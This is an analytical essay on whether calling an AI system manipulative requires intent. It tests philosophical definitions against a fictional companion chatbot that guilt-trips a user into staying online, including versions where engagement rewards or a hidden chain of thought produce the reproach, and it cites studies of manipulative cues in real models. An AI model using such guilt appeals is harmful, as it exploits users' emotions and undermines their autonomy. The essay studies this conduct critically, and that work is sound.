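# Whether manipulation requires intent when the persuader is an AI system

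## The problem of calling an AI system manipulative

In everyday speech, manipulation means influencing a person by means other than reasoning with her. For a long time, philosophers mentioned it mostly in passing, in debates about whether a patient's consent is valid or whether advertising tampers with what people want, and the manipulators in their examples were people. More recently, critics have applied the word to recommendation algorithms, and now to chatbots that run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text.

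The term "manipulation" is awkward to apply to AI systems because many definitions require the manipulator to intend something, and whether an AI system intends anything is disputed. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing the manipulative tactics of language models, treats how manipulation appears when the manipulator is an AI system as an open question. Anyone who has to decide a particular case, such as a regulator handling a complaint about a companion app or a safety team reviewing transcripts, still needs some answer.

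### Manipulation, persuasion and coercion

Writers usually distinguish manipulation from two other kinds of influence, rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion gives a person reasons and evidence to weigh, and it should fail if the reasons are poor and she notices. Coercion changes her options. The coercer makes every choice but one unacceptable, for instance by a threat, and relies on her to choose sensibly. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that the victim's capacity to make decisions stays intact. Manipulation leaves her options mostly unchanged and interferes with how she chooses among them.

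*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, substantially revised March 2026) illustrates the middle ground with ten tactics that Irving might try on Tonya once reasons have failed. For example, he could charm her, nag her, make her doubt her own judgement, or make her feel guilty for preferring what she prefers. The entry cautions that the guilt trip may not be manipulation at all if what Tonya wants to do is seriously immoral. Guilt can be a fitting response to the facts, and pointing that out then comes close to giving a reason.

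Contrasting manipulation with argument and force is not enough to define it, because plenty of influence falls between the two without seeming manipulative, such as a graphic picture of what smoking does to the body, or a good suit at a job interview. Manipulation is influence that is neither force nor the offering of good reasons, but it must also have some further feature, and the disagreement is about what that feature is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which over a hundred independent experts contributed, similarly contrasts manipulation with honest and rational argument, and says that researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation.

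### Three claims in conflict

Intent is one candidate for the missing element, and definitions often express it through an adverb or a short phrase. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), defines manipulation as influencing people's decisions by "deliberately" bypassing or weakening their capacity to reason. In the safety report's definition, one party influences another in order to achieve a goal.

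Intent looks like a natural way to pick out which influence deserves to be called manipulative, since people affect one another's moods and choices all day by means other than reasoning. The encyclopedia gives a somewhat similar example of a man called Jones on a train so crowded that passengers cannot help bumping into one another. Jones uses the crush to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The rival would have been jostled anyway, but that does not excuse Jones, who did it on purpose.

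The trouble starts when this thought meets two others that are also common:

1. Manipulation requires intent on the part of the manipulator.
2. AI systems have no intent, or none that anyone can establish.
3. Some AI systems manipulate people.

If manipulation requires intent and AI systems have no intentions, no AI system manipulates anyone. A weaker claim is that nobody can establish an AI system's intent. In that case, AI systems might manipulate people, but no one could establish that a particular system had done so. The two claims therefore have much the same effect for someone who has to decide a case.

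It is hard to give up any of the three without some loss. The view that AI systems lack intentions is close to common sense, and Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) starts from the observation that algorithms do not seem to have any. Carroll and colleagues think a workable notion of intent for machines is possible, but they find no consensus on how to measure it or how much would be enough. Lawyers have also begun to question the assumption. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that the law can attach consequences to artificial agency without granting AI systems personhood or consciousness, and that intention may no longer belong only to humans as a legal matter.

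The effects of some AI products support the claim that some AI systems manipulate people. According to the safety report, multiple studies have found that products optimised for engagement, including some AI companions, can foster psychological dependence or encourage dangerous actions. The encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tries different content and notifications on a platform's users and keeps whatever increases a target behaviour, such as purchases or time on the site. Such a process could easily settle on methods that we would call manipulation without hesitation if a person had chosen them deliberately. Refusing to use the word because no person chose them seems to rely on a fact about how the company works that makes no difference to the user.

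There are five ways to resolve the conflict. First, one can look for the intent in the people who build, deploy or prompt the system, and treat the system as their instrument. Second, one can argue that the system has intentions of its own. Ward and colleagues (2024) take this possibility seriously and offer a formal definition for inferring a language model's intentions from its behaviour. Third, the training objective, the quantity that training adjusts a system to increase, might stand in for an intention. Fourth, one can drop the requirement of intent and define manipulation in some other way, as Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* does for AI-generated content. Fifth, one can say that machines are "manipulative" only in a loose sense.

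### Intentions and representations

The word "intentional" causes confusion in this debate because philosophers also use it in a technical sense that has little to do with purposes. An intention in the ordinary sense commits an agent to bringing something about and guides its actions toward that goal. A woman who intends to catch the 7.40 train sets an alarm, and if the road is closed, she looks for another way to the station. An intentional state in the technical sense is any state that represents something or is about it. Her belief that the train leaves at 7.40 is intentional in this sense, and so is her fear of missing it, though she could have both without intending to catch the train.

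Evidence that an AI system represents something is therefore not yet evidence that it intends anything. Carroll and colleagues cite research on language models that were trained only on transcripts of a board game, yet appeared to form an internal model of the board. They also mention evidence, which they describe as contested, that language models infer and represent the hidden states of the people who produced their training text. But even if a companion chatbot internally represents its user as lonely or about to leave, that would not show that anything in the system is committed to keeping her there.

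### Where a chatbot's replies come from

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, they run a neural network, a very large web of numerical connections, over billions or trillions of examples of text. The network predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections to improve its predictions. The result is a base model, which continues a piece of text in the manner of its source. The training text includes novels with manipulative characters, and Carroll and colleagues note that developers cannot easily filter such material out because manipulation is often subtle.

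Post-training then adapts the base model to a particular use. Developers may train it on examples of the replies they want. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model's outputs are scored and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The score, called the reward, often reflects people's ratings of the replies, but a company can also base it on clicks or minutes of use. A behaviour is incentivised if it raises the reward that the system receives in training, whether or not anyone foresaw this. Carroll and colleagues suggest that chatbots may sound authoritative even when they are wrong because raters approve of an authoritative tone. They add that an incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, because with limited data or too little training a system may never learn to act on it.

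The company that trains a model (the developer) may not be the company that offers it in a product (the deployer), and both are distinct from the user, who talks to it. A deployer can change a model's behaviour a good deal without further training, usually with a system prompt, a set of written instructions that precedes every conversation and that the user normally does not see.

Akbulut and colleagues measured how much a model's use of manipulative cues depends on being told to use them. Their experiments had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, some of whom discussed public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. For one group, the system prompt gave the model a hidden goal and told it to pursue that goal using particular manipulative cues. For another, the prompt gave a hidden goal without asking for any cues, and told the model not to deceive the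 participant or invent misinformation. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies to the first group contained at least one of eight cues, against 8.8% for the second, and appeals to guilt were among the most frequent cues in both. A second language model counted the cues, after the researchers had checked its judgements against human annotations. The lower figure does not show how often the model uses these cues by default, because the prompt still gave it a covert goal, but it does suggest that a model can appeal to guilt without being told to.

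Many current systems also produce a chain of thought, which is written reasoning that comes before the reply. Developers train models to do this because it helps with difficult problems. As a side effect, the company may hold a text that appears to explain the reply.

### The goodnight case

The following case is fictional, but *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found guilt appeals and similar tactics in 37% of real companion apps' replies to 1,200 simulated farewells.

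A woman uses a companion chatbot, which offers something like friendship in conversation. Late one evening she types that she is going to bed. The chatbot replies, "Oh, already? I'd saved up so much to tell you. Never mind, I should be used to it by now." She feels guilty, though she has done nothing that calls for guilt, and she apologises and stays for another twenty minutes. The reply gave her no good reason to stay up, so it was not rational persuasion, and she was free to close the app at any point, so it was not coercion. The chatbot's words and their effect on her are the same in each of the four versions below.

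In version A, the deployer uses the system prompt to instruct the model to make users feel bad about leaving when they say goodbye, and the model's reply follows that instruction.

In version B, nobody wrote such an instruction. The developer rewarded the model for length of use during training, believing that people stay longer with good company. Conversations in which the model reproached users for saying goodbye lasted longer and so scored higher, and over many rounds of training the reproach became a habit. The developer's staff never chose this behavior and may not know about it. Current training methods could have similar results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users.

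In Version C, the line comes from human writing, again with no instruction to produce it and no reward that favoured it. People in novels and message threads often part with a small reproach, and the model's reply copies that pattern. If the pre-training text had contained fewer sulky goodbyes, the reply might have been a plain good night.

In version D, again without any instruction to keep her talking, the model writes a chain of thought before it replies. The user never sees this text, but the company's logs preserve it, and it includes the sentence "If she feels guilty about going, she will stay." Some researchers already treat such text as evidence. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behaviour in multi-turn conversations, has a category called "doubling down" for cases in which a user points out an error and the model will not admit it. The rule for that category refers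 both to the refusal that the user reads and to a plan, in the model's written thoughts, not to compromise.

Most people will probably say that the woman was manipulated in version A. It is then uncomfortable to deny that she was manipulated in version B, where her evening went exactly the same way, even though no person in B intended her to feel guilty. But in version C, nobody chose the line and no reward favoured it. If it can still be manipulation because of its effect on her, we need to explain why a sad film that kept her up for the same twenty minutes would not be. In version D, the system produced a sentence that would be damning in a person's diary, but the system may have no intentions that the sentence could describe.

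## What intention-based definitions ask of a manipulator

On an intention-based account, influence is manipulation only if the influencer has a certain intention or motive, but philosophers who hold such accounts disagree about what the manipulator has to intend. How much the sentence in version D matters therefore depends on the account. "If she feels guilty about going, she will stay" reads like part of a plan to keep the user talking, but nothing in it suggests that her guilt would be undeserved, or that she should not notice what is happening.

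On the least demanding accounts, a manipulator only has to want some effect on another person and be careless about how she achieves it. Other philosophers require her to choose a method that bypasses the person's reasoning, to want the person to make a mistake, or to want her influence to stay hidden. A complaint that a chatbot manipulated someone could therefore meet one of these definitions but not another.

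### Wanting an effect and not caring how

In "The Mens Rea and Moral Status of Manipulation" (2014), the philosopher Marcia Baron says that the mens rea, or guilty state of mind, of manipulation is "a combination of intent and recklessness" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The manipulator intends to get another person to do what she wants and is reckless about how she does it. According to Baron, she need not intend to mislead anyone and may not even be aware of her aim.

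Suppose a man wants his sister to come home for Christmas. He mentions their mother's health, then his own loneliness, then the money he once lent her, and he stops when she says yes. He does not plan to mislead her, and he would be offended if someone called him manipulative. On Baron's account he may still have manipulated her, because he wanted her to agree and did not much care how he got her to.

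In the same volume as Baron's chapter, Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who give her less attention than she thinks they should. As Manne tells it, the presents seem to be a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, yet Joan does not seem to consciously intend this. Manne later suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to.

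Manne still keeps a role for intention. Her earlier workshop paper, *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* (2012), assumes that manipulative behaviour is intentional, but adds that intentional behaviour need not be entirely deliberate or transparent to the person acting. Its main example is the heroine of the film *Amélie*, who secretly arranges other people's happiness. She convinces a widow, for instance, that the husband who abandoned her had wanted a reconciliation before he died. Although Amélie means well and gains nothing by it, Manne counts her as manipulative, so the required intention need not be selfish or hostile.

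This is probably the easiest kind of intention-based definition for a chatbot to satisfy. Neither Baron nor Manne requires the manipulator to be aware of her aim, so the charge can't be dismissed merely because a program is not conscious of having one. But someone or something must still have the aim. Joan wants her relatives' attention, and an observer could look for evidence of this in her conduct, such as whether the presents stop once her relatives start to call. The goodnight reply works on the user's guilt much as Joan's presents work on her family's. In version C, however, the reply comes from a phrase the model learned from human writing, and nothing in the story corresponds to Joan's wish for attention.

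Recklessness is also difficult to apply to a chatbot. A reckless driver could have driven with care. It is unclear whether a chatbot can take care, or fail to take it, in that sense, although the company that offers it certainly can.

*Interpersonal Manipulation*, by Klenk, defines manipulation by the influencer's carelessness about whether a method shows the other person reasons. A persuader chooses a method because it will show reasons, and would have chosen a different one if it did not. A manipulator chooses whatever works, whether or not it shows reasons, so the method may occasionally be a good argument. Klenk concludes that manipulation can be unintentional, since people who badly need to get their way may sulk or charm without planning to mislead anyone. Yet *Rethinking Manipulation*, a later blog post by Klenk, still defines manipulation as influence aimed at a particular goal, partly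 because accidental influence seems to matter less ethically.

### Choosing a route around reason

Persuaders also intend to influence people, so some philosophers define manipulation by the intentional choice of certain means. Jason Hanna describes it as the intentional use of nonrational means that make the other person's deliberation worse. Moti Gorin describes it as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, writing about doctors and patients in 1992, require the manipulator to apply calculated pressure to what he takes to be the manipulable parts of someone's motivation. The Google DeepMind definition is similar because it refers to "deliberately" bypassing or weakening the capacity to reason.

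Phrases such as "intentional use of nonrational means" can be read in two ways. On the looser reading, a boy who cries on purpose to get an ice cream meets the description, because crying is not an argument, even if he has never thought about the difference between arguments and tears. On the stricter reading, he must choose tears because they bypass his father's judgement. Kligman and Culver's wording is closer to the stricter reading, since their manipulator has at least a rough idea of where the other person is weak.

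The choice between these readings affects version D. If the sentence in the log describes a real state of the system, it names an effect (she will stay) and a means (guilt), which is enough on the looser reading. The stricter reading also requires that the system prefer guilt to an honest invitation because guilt can work even if she has no reason to stay. The sentence does not show whether the system has that preference. An investigator would want to know whether the model considered giving her a reason and rejected it, or whether it makes the same appeal when a good reason is available.

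### Wanting the other person to make a mistake

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) gives the fullest early account of the manipulator's intention. Noggle describes a manipulator as adjusting three psychological levers in another person: belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what she believes she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw her attention to what matters in it. On this view, someone acts manipulatively when he tries to move another person away from these ideals.

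One of Noggle's examples is close to the goodnight case. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to have dinner. It is Gretel's turn, and Hansel sulks. He wants her sympathy to make his preference weigh more with her than it should when the choice is hers. He is not trying to change her beliefs, since she already knows what he would like to eat.

The ideals in question are the influencer's own. Hansel manipulates Gretel if he thinks he is pushing her away from the right setting, even if he is not. Noggle gives two reasons for this. First, lying works the same way, since a person who asserts something she disbelieves has lied even if it turns out to be true. Second, if the definition depended on standards the influencer might not know, people would often manipulate one another without knowing it, and a rule against manipulation would be hard to follow. Under Noggle's definition, the influencer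 can always tell whether an act was manipulative.

This view has consequences that many readers will find hard to accept. A racist who stirs up racial fear, and sincerely believes the fear is warranted, is not manipulating his audience. A child who sulks because she sincerely thinks her wishes should come first is not manipulating anyone either. Noggle accepts both results and says we can criticise these people for other faults, such as racism and selfishness. Gillian Brock asked him about an advertiser who sincerely believes in a non-rational sales pitch, and Noggle replied that, because the advertiser is sincere, the pitch is not manipulation.

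The same reasoning could clear the deployer in version A. If the employee who wrote the instruction sincerely believed that people ought to feel bad about leaving a companion, they were not trying to produce an inappropriate emotion, and so did not act manipulatively on Noggle's definition. That belief is strange, but a milder version is easy to imagine in a company whose staff think their product is good for lonely people.

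For the chatbot itself to qualify, it would need a view of how guilty the user ought to feel, an expectation that its reply would make her feel guiltier than that, and the aim of making her feel that way. The sentence in version D supplies at most the expectation that guilt will keep her there. To fit Noggle's definition, it would need an addition something like "she has done nothing wrong, but". The chatbot also says in its reply that it had saved up things to tell her, which is presumably false. Noggle counts lying as manipulation, but to lie in this sense is to assert something one does not believe, intending someone else to believe it. Calling the line a lie therefore presupposes that the chatbot has beliefs and intentions.

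Other philosophers also hold that a manipulator intends the other person to fail in some way, but they describe the failing differently. Claudia Mills says a manipulator offers reasons she knows are bad, disguised as good ones. Massimo Renzo says a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their own reasons, in order to make them fall short.

Noggle has also developed his own view. In a 2025 book, he defends what he calls the Mistake Account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises as the view that manipulation is influence that operates by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty belief, desire or emotion, as before, but it can also be an akratic choice, one made against one's own better judgement, so the account now covers pressure as well as trickery. A person who gives in to nagging may believe nothing false, but she does something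 she thinks unwise.

The summary describes how the influence works but not what the influencer was trying to do. As a complete definition, it would cover all four versions of the goodnight case, provided that the user's guilt was misplaced or that she stayed up against her better judgement. If the manipulator must also intend the mistake, as Noggle's 1996 definition required, versions B and C are excluded again. Noggle has since conceded, in his encyclopedia entry, that Baron and Manne offer "compelling reasons" to think that requiring an intention to lead the target astray is too strong.

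### Wanting the influence to stay hidden

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally hidden influence on another person's decision-making. The influence either works without her awareness or undermines assumptions that people can normally rely on, so that she could not easily become aware of it. They also discuss at length how manipulators exploit weaknesses in the way people decide, and how digital platforms can target a particular user's weaknesses, but they treat these as means of imposing a hidden influence and hold that hiddenness is the only strictly necessary condition.

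Susser and colleagues give two examples of friends trying to influence whether you drink. In the first, your friends know that you ought not to drink and openly parade fine martinis in front of you. They have not manipulated you, even if you give in, because you can see what they are doing and take it into account when you decide. In the second, your friends hear that you plan to spend the evening drinking, which you agree you should not do. They post articles online about the calories in alcohol, knowing that you are likely to see them, and you stay sober without realising why the articles appeared. Susser and colleagues say that these friends have manipulated you, although you made a better decision by your own standards.

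They apply the same test to Uber's driver app, and the result bears directly on the goodnight case. When drivers tried to log off, the app might ask, "Are you sure you want to go offline?", and add that demand was high. Susser and colleagues conclude that these messages are not manipulative because they are neither hidden nor significantly targeted, even though they play on people's attachment to goals. They would judge differently if Uber secretly timed the messages for when drivers' bills were due. By the same reasoning, a companion app that openly asked its users to stay a little longer would probably not be manipulating them.

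The reproach in the goodnight case is as visible as Uber's message, but the user may well be wrong about where it comes from. Susser and colleagues also give an example of this kind of mistake. People who see a frightening picture on a cigarette packet assume that a health authority put it there to discourage smoking. If they learned that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce the pictures, in order to turn smokers into drinkers, they would rightly feel manipulated, even though the pictures were always in plain view. In version A, the user takes the reproach for a sign of her companion's mood, but the companion is following an instruction that she never sees.

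Companies routinely hide system prompts whatever they contain, so hiding this one does not establish that the deployer wanted users not to know about this instruction in particular. It may well have wanted that, since a guilt trip is unlikely to work once the app has announced it. In version B, the developer's staff did not choose the reproach and may not know of it, so they can hardly have meant to conceal it. In version D, the company's interface hides the chain of thought from the user, but the sentence itself expresses no wish to conceal anything.

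The usual objection to defining manipulation by hiddenness is that people call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulation even though they are hard to miss. Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield have tried to answer it by requiring only that the manipulator misrepresent his intentions or keep them deniable, even if the influence itself is obvious. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a teenager who nags for a new phone and makes no secret of her intention. Susser and colleagues accept that blatant guilt trips are not manipulation. They argue that someone who knows she is being made to feel guilty either cannot resist, in which case it is coercion, or can resist and acts on a bad reason. This leaves little room for someone who recognizes the guilt trip, could in principle ignore it, and is affected by it anyway.

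A persuader can also intend to hide an influence, or intend to cause a mistake, without intending both. Hansel wants Gretel to make a mistake but sulks in full view of her, while the friends with the calorie articles hide what they are doing but hope for a better decision. Proving that a company concealed its methods therefore does not prove that it wanted its users to go wrong, or vice versa.

### What intent explains

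The best reason for requiring some intention is that it separates cases that look the same from outside. Noggle points out that a vivid account of starving children can play on someone's emotions or bring her to give their suffering the importance it deserves. Conditioning can be brainwashing or behaviour therapy. A list of forbidden techniques would condemn both uses of each technique or neither, but we can distinguish them by the direction in which the influencer means to move the other person. Likewise, a companion chatbot that reminds a user that her brother is still waiting for her call may make her feel guilty, and it may be right to do so.

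Intent also separates manipulation from influences that nobody directs at anyone. Hunger, the weather or a tune in a shop can affect a person's decision without her noticing. Susser and colleagues think that such accidental influences do not usually undermine her sense of being the author of her choices, because she expects them, whereas she does not expect someone to be secretly arranging her surroundings. They cite the hero of *The Truman Show*, whose whole world is a television set and whose reasonable assumptions about the people around him are wrong.

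Requiring intention also makes the victim's complaint easier to understand. A person who stays up because a friend worked on her guilt has a complaint against the friend that she wouldn't have against a sad film that kept her up. Renzo explains the difference by saying that the manipulator turns the victim's ability to act for reasons against her and uses it for his own ends. She still makes the decision, but it is part of his plan. Without an intention he would have no plan, and her loss would look more like bad luck.

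These arguments are persuasive about people, but they do not all support the same requirement. A driver who looks at his phone and hits a cyclist wrongs the cyclist without intending to. The idea that manipulation wrongs its victim therefore fits Baron's recklessness about as well as it fits Noggle's intention to lead astray. The point about accidental influence is a reason not to count the weather as a manipulator, but the reproach in version B is not much like the weather. Nobody planned it, but the app came to use it regularly because it kept users in conversation. A user who found that out might well feel manipulated, and it would be odd to tell her to regard the reproach as she would bad weather.

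Noggle takes *acting manipulatively*, rather than *being manipulated*, as the basic notion and defines it by the actor's intention. This makes sense if the purpose is to judge the actor. But a user who complains about an app is more likely to ask whether she was manipulated, and it takes a further argument to show that the answer depends entirely on someone else's state of mind.

### Manipulation that nobody planned

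Doubts about the intent requirement arise even when the manipulator is human. Adults readily call some of small children's behavior manipulative, though the children are too young to have the complicated intentions that some theories require. Other people manipulate out of habit. The encyclopedia quotes Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, who describes manipulation as an integral part of how some patients with personality disorders deal with others. The entry says that age or illness may make these children and patients less blameworthy, but that it would be strange if a theory implied they could not act manipulatively at all.

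Defenders of intent can answer that a habitual act may still have a purpose. A man who has sulked for thirty years no longer decides to sulk, but he still does it to get his way, and he tends to stop once he has. A child who cries for an ice cream wants the ice cream, even if she has no view about her father's reasoning. This reply works well for less demanding definitions, but not for one that requires the child to intend her father to make a mistake. Noggle responded in 1996 by denying that the sincerely self-important child manipulates.

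A defender of conscious intent can insist that Joan's presents are not manipulative, but this seems to excuse her too easily. Another reply is that she intends to make her relatives feel guilty without knowing it. This preserves the link between manipulation and intention, but it gives up one of Noggle's main reasons for defining manipulation from the influencer's point of view, which was that influencers can always tell whether they are manipulating someone. If Joan has the intention but cannot tell, her relatives may be better placed to judge than she is, and they would have to judge from the pattern of her behaviour, as an outsider would with a chatbot.

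Klenk raises a different problem: many manipulators do not aim to cause a faulty belief or emotion in the other person. A husband who cannot cook tells his wife to eat her lunch or he will hurt himself. A school cafeteria manager who wants pupils to eat well puts the salad where they are most likely to take it. A politician who cares nothing for the environment gives sound arguments for protecting it because voters like those arguments. Klenk regards all three as manipulators, though any mistake they cause in the other person's beliefs or emotions is at most a side effect.

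The three cases are not equally convincing. The Mistake Account can accommodate the husband's case, since his wife may well give in against her better judgement. Many people would say that the politician's voters were not manipulated but heard good arguments from a hypocrite. The cafeteria manager poses the most trouble for Noggle's earlier definition, because the manager chooses a means that works without the pupils' reflection but has no wish to lead them astray. Anyone who considers this manipulation can require only an intention about how the influence works, or mere carelessness about it.

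Klenk's example of peer pressure comes closest to influence without a plan. Taylor needs a cheap room in an expensive city and ends up in a fraternity house where everyone drinks heavily. He hates drinking but feels he has to join in to keep his place. Klenk treats this as a standard case of manipulation, although nobody in the example, as described, sets out to make Taylor drink. Perhaps each member of the house drinks because the others do. If so, Klenk's later requirement of a goal seems to exclude the case, unless the custom itself can have a purpose. Defenders of an intent requirement would say that the house has a bad custom and that calling it manipulative adds nothing. Version C is similar, since the model's reproach also comes from a custom, one found in human writing.

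A more radical response is to deny that any single condition is necessary. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that no item on the usual list, from deceptiveness to pressure, has to be present in every case of manipulation. Shlomo Cohen develops the idea in a 2025 book, treating manipulation as a matter of resemblance to clear examples. The features that bring a case closer to those examples include intending to operate someone like a mechanism, exploiting her psychological vulnerabilities, and having effects that she does not want. On this view, the absence of intent weakens the charge against a chatbot but does not defeat it. The drawback is that manipulation has no sharp boundary, and a regulator who has to draw one gets little guidance on where it should go.

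Noggle's definition is hard to apply, even for those who accept it. In Noggle's example, Smith makes Jones very angry about something. To decide whether Smith acted manipulatively, one would have to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be and already is, and what effect Smith expects to have on him. Because outsiders can rarely find this out, Noggle suggests that a society wanting to discourage manipulation should teach people to examine their own intentions and feel guilty about manipulative ones, rather than rely on blame and punishment. This may be good advice for friends and couples, but it offers a safety team little help with a chatbot, which may have no intentions to examine and no capacity for guilt.

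Susser and colleagues have a more usable proposal. They note that a finding of manipulation requires evidence of both the suspected manipulator's intentions and the effect on the victim, and that the effect is often impossible to establish. They therefore focus on "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Nobody then has to show that a particular user changed her mind, and the question becomes what a company's staff should have foreseen rather than what they intended. Intention still matters, because the reasonable person has to foresee manipulation, which for Susser and colleagues includes an intention to hide. A developer that rewards a model for length of use, as in version B, could perhaps have foreseen that the model would learn to make people feel guilty. It is less clear that the developer could have foreseen an intention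 to conceal this, since nobody had one.

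## Finding the intent in the people who build, deploy or prompt the system

When a forged letter deceives its reader, the intent to deceive is the forger's. Many people would similarly treat a manipulative chatbot as a tool of whoever built, deployed or prompted it. This view keeps both the requirement of intent and the common-sense idea that programs intend nothing. But it works only if one of these people intended something that amounts to manipulation, and wanting a popular product is not enough.

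### Intent that a machine inherits

Fogg set out an early version of this view in *Persuasive Computers* (1998), defining persuasion as an attempt to shape, reinforce or change what people do, feel or think. An attempt requires an intention, so a rainstorm that leads people to buy umbrellas has not persuaded them. But if an umbrella manufacturer could make it rain, the storm might count as one of its persuasive tactics.

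Machines have no intentions, according to Fogg, so a computer is persuasive only if the people who create, distribute or adopt it intend to affect someone's attitudes or behaviour. The computer then inherits their intent, which is one of three kinds. Endogenous intent comes from the designer or producer, as with video games designed to teach children good health habits. Exogenous intent comes from someone who gives the technology to another person in order to change them. Fogg's example is a mother who gives her son a Palm Pilot, a pocket organiser of the time, hoping he will become more organised. Autogenous intent comes from people who adopt a technology to change themselves, such as a dieter who buys a calorie counter.

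One device can inherit several kinds of intent. Fogg imagines a recycling bin that thanks office workers for their waste paper. Both its designers and the managers who install it want people to recycle. The categories blur with a companion chatbot, because a deployer who writes a system prompt both distributes the product and helps to create it. The user may also have intentions. Unlike the woman in the goodnight case, she might ask the chatbot to scold her if she is still awake at midnight. The guilt would then be her own idea, and few people would say that the chatbot manipulated her.

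Fogg admitted that inferring intent is "tricky business", since observers can see an intention where there is none or miss one that exists. Intending to influence someone is also not enough for manipulation. The mother with the Palm Pilot intends to affect her son, which makes the device persuasive in Fogg's sense, but she is not manipulating him. To show manipulation, one has to show that the people behind a system also intended whatever else the chosen definition requires, such as bypassing users' reason, leading them into a mistake, or hiding the influence. It is usually easy to establish that a company wanted its users to stay longer, but this does not establish the further intention.

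### From an instruction to a foreseeable risk

Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, describes several ways to trace an AI system's intention to its designers. They range from what the designers directly intended, to what they knew was likely, to what they could only have foreseen.

The strongest evidence is an instruction to manipulate. In version A, the system prompt names both the effect the deployer wants and the means of producing it. This satisfies most intention-based definitions, setting aside complications about what whoever wrote the instruction sincerely believed or wished to hide. Many real instructions are probably less explicit. A prompt such as "keep the user engaged" states an end and leaves the means to the model. The model may then appeal to guilt without being told to, as it sometimes did in the Google DeepMind experiments. A deployer who writes such a prompt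 intends to keep people talking, but may never have considered using guilt.

Marketing is limited as evidence in the same way. Krook quotes the app-store description of Replika, a companion chatbot, which told users that they could form "an actual emotional connection" with it. Krook treats this as a direct intention, so that if users become attached to the app, its designers intended that outcome. This seems right, but a company is unlikely to advertise that its product will make people feel guilty, so its public statements will mostly reveal its ends rather than its means.

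A developer might reward a model for how long people use it, knowing from earlier tests that models trained this way learn to reproach users for leaving. Nobody instructs the model to do this, but lawyers would say the developer has an oblique or indirect intention. Krook illustrates the idea with Jeremy Bentham's example of a hunter who shoots at a deer, knowing that he is also likely to hit King William II. Krook applies it to Replika, whose designers might directly intend to give people an artificial friend and indirectly intend to hold their attention for long periods.

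The developer is arguably closer to full intention than the hunter. Hitting the king does not help the hunter get his deer, but the reproach produces the extra minutes the developer wants. A developer who knows this and chooses the reward anyway is relying on guilt as a means, even though the training process discovered that guilt works. This would probably satisfy a definition based on the intentional use of nonrational means, and it more easily satisfies Baron's combination of intent and recklessness. To meet Noggle's 1996 definition, the developer would also have to regard the guilt as undeserved, as most people would when someone has only said goodnight.

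If the developer knew that the reward would produce guilt trips, it is defensible to say that it intended them. If it knew only that the reward might do so, a better word is recklessness, which means knowingly taking a risk without good reason. Published warnings that training may reward manipulation make it harder for a developer to plead ignorance, but reading them is not enough to know how a particular model will behave.

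A company may also learn about the effect only after release. Suppose the developer's staff in version B read some transcripts, find the reproach and leave the model as it is. Whether this shows intent depends on their reasons. One company might keep the reproach because guilty users stay longer, in which case it has adopted a method it had not originally chosen. Another might keep it because retraining is expensive, and would be happy for the habit to disappear. The difference would show if the reproach stopped lengthening conversations, because the first company would look for something to replace it and the second would not. The second company is reckless or worse, but it does not aim to make anyone feel guilty.

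If manipulation requires intent, discovery after release has an odd consequence. Suppose the staff read the transcripts on a Tuesday and decide to exploit what they have found. On a strict intention-based account, a user who stayed up on Wednesday was manipulated but a user who stayed up on Monday was not, although both read the same words from the same model. This is less absurd than it sounds, because a similar change happens when a shopkeeper's scales read too heavy. At first he overcharges his customers by mistake, but once he notices and keeps using the scales, he is cheating them. The question is then whether "manipulate" is more like "cheat", which requires knowledge, or more like "overcharge", which does not.

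The weakest evidence of intent is that a harmful influence was foreseeable. Krook imagines the designer of a social media algorithm who directly intends to show people interesting content and indirectly intends to draw their attention away from other activities. It is also foreseeable that some users will become isolated, whether or not the designer thought of it. Krook says that intention can be imputed on this basis, by the civil standard of negligence. But negligent people need not have had the outcome in mind, so imputing an intention to them means choosing to treat them as if they had one. Fogg distinguished a technology's intended impact from its unintended side effects, and this distinction disappears if everything foreseeable counts as intended.

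Negligence satisfies hardly any intention-based definition of manipulation. Even the "manipulative practices" that Susser and colleagues describe involve an intention to hide. Someone who thinks foreseeability is enough would do better to drop the intent requirement openly than to stretch "intention" to cover a failure to think.

### Messages that nobody read

The view of AI as a tool works best for fraud. Suppose a scammer uses a language model to write text messages that seem to come from a child in trouble, and sends them to thousands of parents. Tarsney points out that the law can treat scammers who generate phishing messages, which trick people into giving up money or information, as if they had written the messages themselves. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, agrees that the intent to trick is clearly recognisable in such cases. Fogg's categories fit a little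 loosely, since the parents receive only the model's output, not the technology itself. But the scammer is using the model much as an earlier scammer would have used a typewriter.

In a blog post, Klenk adds that few fraudsters deceive for the sake of deceiving, because what they care about is the money. This is true, but they still intend to deceive. The scam can only work if the parents believe the message, so the scammer intends them to believe it as a means to getting the money.

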